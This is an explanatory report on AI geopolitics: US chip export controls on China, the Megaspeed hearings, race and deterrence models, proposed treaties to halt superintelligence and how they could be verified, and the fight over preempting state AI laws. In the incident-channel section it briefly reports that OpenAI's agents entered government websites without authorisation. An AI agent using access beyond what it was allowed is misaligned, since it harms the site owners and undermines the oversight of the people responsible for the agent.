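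Advocates of selling worry more about Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and switching is slow and expensive. If Nvidia leaves China, they learn Huawei's system instead, and Huawei earns the money to improve that system and may in time sell it to the rest of the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had called the controls a failure in May and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years.

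However, selling chips to China makes it dependent on American suppliers only if Chinese companies buy them, and in 2025 Beijing told its companies to hold back when Washington was ready to sell. Huawei's output also seems to be limited more by how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make than by demand. If so, selling Nvidia chips adds to China's total supply without reducing Huawei's sales much. The argument for selling is stronger when it concerns China's long-term chipmaking capacity, because a home market guaranteed by export controls gives Chinese firms a reason to invest for a decade.

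### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Evidence of the controls' effect is indirect, because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, in an incomplete dataset, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%.

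Yet Chinese models have stayed close, usually within six to twelve months by Amodei's estimate. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its well-known January 2025 release, on only 2,048 H800 chips. Critics of the controls treat this as proof that scarcity makes developers more efficient. But the H800 could be legally sold to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of the effect of closing it.

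*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in other countries, which was legal for most of this period.

The controls have probably limited how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve more than they have limited the quality of the laboratories' best model. These limits could matter more as AI does more of the research, because automated researchers need chips too. It is unclear how a strict and steady policy would have worked, since the United States has not tried one.

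### Megaspeed and the December hearings

The dispute over smuggling reached a crisis over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that Megaspeed was a route for chips into China and that Alice Huang, one of its former executives, had links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had an undisclosed relationship with her. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted on 1 December that public records did not establish that chips were illegally diverted or that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset.

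That day two House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. In a prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by evening Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Meeks's account of the concession does not identify Megaspeed as the route. According to the Republican summary of the interview, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made.

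Nvidia says nobody in government told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a particular customer needs a licence. Nvidia stopped the sales voluntarily in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators had asked for its sales records. Meeks therefore wants to know why the administration didn't share its concerns, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. If Nvidia's account is correct, the affair is at least partly a failure of capacity, because the government had a rule and suspicions about Megaspeed but didn't apply the rule in time.

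The Senate Banking Committee then held the public hearing on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit. In the same statement, she called for an end to unlimited AI development (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wants limits on both American companies and Chinese access to their technology, a combination that the simplest form of the competitive argument does not allow for.

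### The defence bill

The hearings helped advance three bills that had been in the works for months. Senator Jim Banks had added his AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. Beijing denounced all three bills, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the White House to soften or remove the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on the day of his hearing.

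House Republicans released the text on 8 December. Through it, Congress is plainly trying to make the next reversal harder. The South Korean report *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) sets out the terms. Commerce would have to refuse every licence to sell AI chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. It could not change that level for 18 months, which would rule out Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least that long. Sales of weaker controlled chips, such as the H200, could continue, but shipments of each chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number supplied to American customers. Commerce would also have to show Congress each application and draft licence at least 15 days before approving it.

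Other provisions would make a ban harder to evade by requiring a security mechanism for detecting diversion in data-centre chips sold abroad, and a licence for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of advanced computing power overseas. The MATCH Act, the part aimed at chipmaking equipment, names ASML's immersion lithography machines. If allies do not adopt matching controls, Washington would extend its own to their equipment, which the Dutch government has called unacceptable. Existing factories in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung would be exempt from the new equipment controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said that lawmakers had softened the act but that it would still stop sales of several critical tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

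The bill would give advocates of denial a ban on the best chips while leaving advocates of selling a smaller legal trade in older ones. As of 9 December, it still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature.

### A model of the race

People on both sides of this dispute generally assume that a bigger lead is better. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show why it might also be safer. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

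A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

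s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The table shows this level for a small and a large lead.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

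Export controls aim to increase the lead (Δ), which makes the leader much safer at either level of enmity (e). But they may also increase enmity. If a policy doubles both, the leader's safety does not change.

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both teams then choose complete safety and the risk is zero. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead. When enmity and μ are both low, however, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need for an agreement.

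The model leaves out options that real governments have. Its teams choose once and cannot negotiate, steal each other's work or sabotage it. Capabilities are fixed, so nobody can catch up by building better chips, as advocates of selling expect China to do. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds time by having participants race through many rounds, in which unsafe ones move faster and safe ones give up some of their payoff. A race that will end soon can then be compared with one that will last for years.

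The model also assumes that teams calculate coolly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed participants towards unsafe choices, beyond what their attitudes to risk explained. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that putting a rival further behind could make the rival more reckless, whereas in the model a second team that is far enough behind stays there.

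### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China would let the other gain dominance through superintelligence. If one state tried, its rivals would have strong reason to disable the project, first with spies and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the situation. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper proposes that states spell out how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities. It also recommends tight controls on chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and more chip manufacturing at home. But it opposes a crash national project to build superintelligence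 first, because China would see it coming and respond.

The main objection to deterrence is that states may not detect a rival's breakthrough in time, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a breakthrough in an algorithm may leave no trace outside one building. A state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acts on a hunch. Copies of a model's weights may also survive the loss of a data centre. Supporters can answer that deterrence needs only a serious risk of discovery, and that AI companies are not hard to spy on. That may be true of a project with thousands of staff, but less so of one in which AI does most of the work.

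### Why some precautionary writers support the controls

Amodei wants both slower frontier AI development and tighter export controls. These goals are compatible because a longer lead over China lets American companies spend more time on safety and still stay ahead. Chip tracking could also help inspectors enforce a later agreement to limit training, which appeals to people who want a much longer slowdown than any lead would allow.

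The controls could make such an agreement less likely by adding to the hostility between the two governments. There is also no guarantee that anyone will use the time well. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race is likely to divert time and money from safety research. A company that gains six months on its Chinese competitors still has American ones close behind, and the defence bill's chip provisions would not require any company to spend the extra time on safety.

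## The US-China incident channel and the draft treaties

Advocates of the coordination-based orientation doubt that a lead over a rival can keep anyone safe. A computer worm written by a Chinese model could shut down an American hospital, and thieves could take an American model's weights to any country. Each government therefore depends on the other's precautions as well as its own, but fears that the other would exploit its restraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, restraint has to be mutual, and rivals will accept it only if they can verify each other's compliance.

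Supporters disagree about how much to ask for. The weakest agreements only require governments to talk, while the strongest would make them stop frontier development and let inspectors in.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

On 24 September 2026, hours before his White House summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control.

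The White House announced the results late the next day. According to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement that also mentioned the channel and a November dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

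These statements commit the two governments to very little. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

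A channel could still prevent China from mistaking an intrusion by stray AI agents for a deliberate American attack. OpenAI had disclosed that same month that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. If similar agents got into a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might have only hours to decide whether it was an attack. A prompt call with technical details would at least give them another explanation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to that hotline.

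The comparison also shows that the channel lacks an agreed definition of what to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, so officials knew what to report. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds similar arrangements in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives countries a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, and international health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act in a given emergency and what they would do. Two governments could start with a short list of incidents and a deadline for reporting them.

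A definition would not make either side use the channel. Sending an alert reveals to a rival that a model is dangerous and that its developer has lost control of it, which is a good reason to stay silent. The other side may also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon.

### The Shenzhen summit in November

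The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would go further than the incident channel, because testing happens before any harm. But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

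In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks. The Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said in an interview that he and Xi favoured some minimum guardrails, but they had not discussed what the minimum would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. This was a real change of tone from eight weeks earlier, when Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but it was not yet a policy.

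Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would also be very hard to check, because an officer who approved a machine's choice of target after two seconds would count as involved, and no foreign inspector could tell how long the officer took. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

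Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, Gilad Abiri proposes discussing the duties developers must meet before releasing a system. Supporters of the channel can argue that its real value lies in such subjects, since officials who have met regularly can take up harder questions later. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures, so even people who want a complete halt have reason to support the channel.

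### The draft agreement against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the "Off Switch" proposal. They think building superintelligence with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and they consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The newer draft is an attempt to work out how states could enforce one.

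The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would limit training compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit is far below the frontier. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that proved too high might be impossible to correct.

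To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would track new chips as factories produced them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later allow fewer visits.

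The draft also prohibits research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this prohibited research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

Hesitant states would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that still refused could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If such a state were working toward superintelligence anyway, members could use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording that could permit sabotage and perhaps force. Treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, so a government could reasonably object to punishment under one it had rejected. Scher and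 colleagues would answer that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an expert consensus on methods, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that inspections might expose secrets.

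### Plan A and the nuclear models

Other proposals for a strong agreement would let some frontier work continue. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, classified plans for reducing AI risk according to how much political will they require. His Plan A assumes enough will for an international agreement that largely ends the race and allows perhaps ten years of slower development, with heavy spending on safety. Plan D, at the other end, assumes a careless company with a few worried employees. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wants many years of slowdown, also calls its international proposal Plan A. A slowdown gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a halt, but it may be harder to police because inspectors have to decide whether a permitted project is moving too fast, rather than only detect large training runs, which a halt would ban.

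*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, borrows from the two main institutions of the nuclear system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their reactors and materials, and helps them with uses such as power generation and cancer treatment.

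Belfield's International AI Agency would have the same two tasks, spreading benefits and checking safeguards. Companies would first have to report large training runs to their own governments, and might later need approval before starting them. The agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Every chip would have an identity number and a record of its owners, and auditors would inspect a random sample.

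Belfield expects frontier training to continue under these institutions, ideally in a joint project of the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Scher and colleagues' proposal needs China from the start. If a small group of trusted states can manage the risk, Belfield's sequence is more practical, because allies already share intelligence and trade in chips. But rivals might see the allied project as a bid for dominance, and China could have built a separate supply chain by the time the project's members offered terms.

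### Verification and its limits

The concentrated supply chain that makes chip export controls possible would also help inspectors. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the chain, whereas each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The largest training run possible by 2030 might need a 5-gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as a city of a million people and be impossible to hide from satellites or the local electricity company.

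Inspectors could also check the chips remotely. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared job. The method protects business secrets because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is calculating.

The trouble is that a much lower limit requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The number of chips needed for a training run is then

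chips = total FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ × seconds of training).

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over 100 days needs about 116 chips, which fit into 15 servers. Smugglers may have brought around 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. If all of them matched an H100 and inspectors found 99%, the missing 1,400 could still perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 12 times the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, and focus on the number of chips missed rather than the percentage.

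One such violation would probably not be a catastrophe. The resulting model might be no better than those already in use, and the limit is set low to leave a margin for mistakes. But the margin shrinks as researchers find better methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach the same level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, after t years a developer would need only 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. The table shows what that would mean for the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring.

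| Years of further progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | About 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the figure falls below 10²², where the draft requires no approval. The coalition could lower its limits each year, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could also reduce the compute needed faster than the limits fall. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

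The compute limits depend on the research ban, but the ban is the hardest part for inspectors to verify because a new algorithm may leave little for outsiders to see. The draft would restrict permitted medium-sized runs to approved methods, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of forbidden research. This would not catch a researcher who kept a discovery secret and waited to use it.

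Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. When developers train a model to complete tasks, most of the computing goes into generating trial answers, and chips do much the same work when they serve customers. An inspector who saw only the workload could easily mistake one for the other.

Scher and colleagues say that their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it when it was published in November 2025, but that further AI advances could weaken it. They wanted development to stop before AI could automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. According to Amodei, recursive self-improvement had already begun by September 2026. An agreement drafted now would probably need stricter controls on use, and therefore more intrusive inspections.

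### Whether states would cheat

Governments have broken arms-control agreements. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then obtained broader powers to look for undeclared sites. Critics can take this history as proof that inspections fail, but it also suggests that inspections can improve.

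How good the inspections must be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Let G be the value of breaking the agreement undetected, P the penalty for being caught, and q the chance that other states notice in time to stop the project. Cheating does not pay if

q × P > (1 − q) × G, or q > G ÷ (G + P).

Inspectors need to succeed more than half the time if the gain and the penalty are equal, and more than 90% of the time if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance would consider the gain very large, so ordinary sanctions might not deter it.

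But G also depends on what governments believe about alignment. For a leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone, G would be negative, and cheating would make no sense even without inspectors. A leader who thinks the danger is real for other people's projects but manageable for his own might sign the agreement and then break it, so verification matters most when governments are only partly convinced of the danger.

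Critics can also ask who would judge a violation, since the Executive Council would begin with two members and either might be the accused. The draft addresses this by having the United States and China each run its own verification, so neither has to rely on a joint verdict. A state that found a violation would still have to persuade the rest of the coalition, and its best evidence might come from spies it could not expose.

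### Lock-in and the smaller states

A halt would also preserve the existing ranking, because companies that already had large models could keep selling them while nobody could train a competitor above the limit. The NPT has a similar fault. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and India, which has always considered this discriminatory, never signed. Defenders of the superintelligence draft can answer that it also forbids the United States and China to go further, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers build more weapons as long as they promised to negotiate disarmament. This is a good answer for governments but a weaker one for a start-up in Brazil that wants to compete with OpenAI.

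Smaller states would have little say under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want few countries to have the power to change the rules so that the coalition can respond quickly. They would consider adding states with particular leverage over AI, which might help the Netherlands, the home of ASML, but not Kenya. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a poor country without the staff to run a certified regulator could lose access to advanced chips even if it posed no danger. The proposed agency's duty to spread benefits is meant to offset this, but rich members would have to pay for it.

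The United Nations includes smaller states, though it has no power to limit what anyone builds. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only civilian AI. They require more of governments than a hotline does, because the discussions are regular and public, but far less than a treaty with inspectors would.

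The panel might still make a treaty easier to reach. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Governments have the same problem with AI, since nobody knows which training run would be too large. A panel that both the US and China trusted could at least narrow the range of estimates. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later, though emissions kept rising for decades.

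In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. A year later, Xi repeated the call for shared rules and technical standards. The proposal appeals to developing countries that want technology and training. It would also give China influence over standards without requiring Chinese laboratories to accept limits on compute.

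The United States has resisted both routes. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN panel's members, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 countries voted in favour. According to Stan, it has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. This leaves smaller states to press their case in bodies that the country with the most advanced models does not support.

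## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

In the United States, the question of who gets a say over AI became a dispute about whether states may regulate it at all. Since 2025, the Trump administration and much of the industry have tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Their opponents disagree about what AI rules should contain, but most share the argument behind the democratic orientation, that people should have the power to make decisions affecting everyone only if citizens can challenge those decisions and remove whoever made them.

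### Authority, expertise and three routes to accountability

The political philosopher Philip Pettit explained in *Republicanism* (1997) why this applies even to powerful people who behave well. Someone with a kind master is still not free, because the master could stop being kind at any time and there would be nobody to complain to. By the same reasoning, an AI company that holds back a dangerous model may be choosing wisely, but everyone else depends on the company continuing to do so.

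Expert agencies are easier to control, because a legislature can rewrite their powers. But expertise gives them no authority of their own. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but knows no better than a nurse how much of that risk is worth accepting for faster medical progress. The American political scientist Robert Dahl made this case against "guardianship", or rule by the best qualified, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Many voters do accept unelected economists setting interest rates at central banks, but a legislature usually chose the banks' goal and can change it.

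Accountability also requires more than openness. Under Mark Bovens's widely used definition (2007), an organisation is accountable to a body if it must explain its conduct to that body, the body can question it and pass judgement, and it may face consequences. Frontier companies publish long explanations of what they do, but nobody outside them can impose consequences for most of their decisions.

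Elected legislatures can set rules before any harm occurs, and voters can replace their members. But legislatures are slow, and companies lobby them.

Courts don't need a majority. One injured person can sue, and a judge can make the company hand over internal documents. But lawsuits mostly follow the harm, and they deter poorly when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a model has probability p of causing a loss L, and the company has assets W. If L is greater than W, the company expects to pay only

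p × W, not p × L.

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss to everyone is $100 billion. The company can pay at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it will probably spend too little on safety.

Citizens can also vote on a question directly or join a citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations.

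Preempting state laws would leave Congress as the only legislature open to people worried about AI. It could also remove some of the laws they sue under.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senate Republicans then made federal money for internet infrastructure conditional on compliance with the moratorium, as Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*.

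Supporters of preemption start from the fact that a model is the same product in every state. Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, counts more than 1,000 state bills that the moratorium would have stopped. Each could define AI differently or require a different report, and complying would be harder for a start-up than for Microsoft, which has more lawyers. Supporters add that following fifty sets of rules would take time that American companies need to compete with Chinese ones. They also doubt that states can judge the technology. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, and no state has the classified information that a test for weapons risks may require.

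The patchwork is less severe than it looks from the number of bills, because most never become law and many dealt with deepfakes or hiring software, which have little to do with training frontier models. Companies can also follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, as carmakers often did with California's emission limits. But this is a problem for the democratic orientation, because if California's rules govern a model that Texans use, Texans are subject to legislators they cannot vote out. A federal law would solve that problem, whereas the moratorium would have left both states without rules.

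Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on child safety and privacy. Other Republicans worried about jobs and the rights of state governments, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports. Trade unions also opposed the moratorium. On the precautionary side, Amodei publicly opposed it because it offered no federal law in return. The coalition agreed only on who should be able to write AI laws, which probably explains why it was so broad and why its members have found it easier to block federal bills than to write one.

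Blackburn briefly accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the main Senate sponsor, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the new version "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, which the Senate voted to do by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

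The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even so, almost no senator thought voters would reward a vote to keep it.

### The December order and the federal bills

Republican leaders tried that autumn to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework (quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, required a review to identify objectionable ones,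 and restricted some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that did not comply.

Critics could say that the president was pursuing alone what the Senate had almost unanimously rejected. His defenders could answer that the whole country elected him, and that he also asked Congress for a statute. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* describes the law he wanted as a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws but protect children and respect copyright.

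States kept legislating in 2026, while debate in Congress moved to bills that offered federal rules in exchange for some preemption, such as the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. This exchange divides the 2025 coalition. People who mainly fear catastrophe might accept the loss of state laws in return for mandatory federal testing, but people who mainly want to protect children or workers might lose state laws and get nothing in return. Amodei's proposed federal minimum would avoid this trade by leaving most stricter state laws in place. None of the bills had become law by the November election.

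### Campaign money and the midterms

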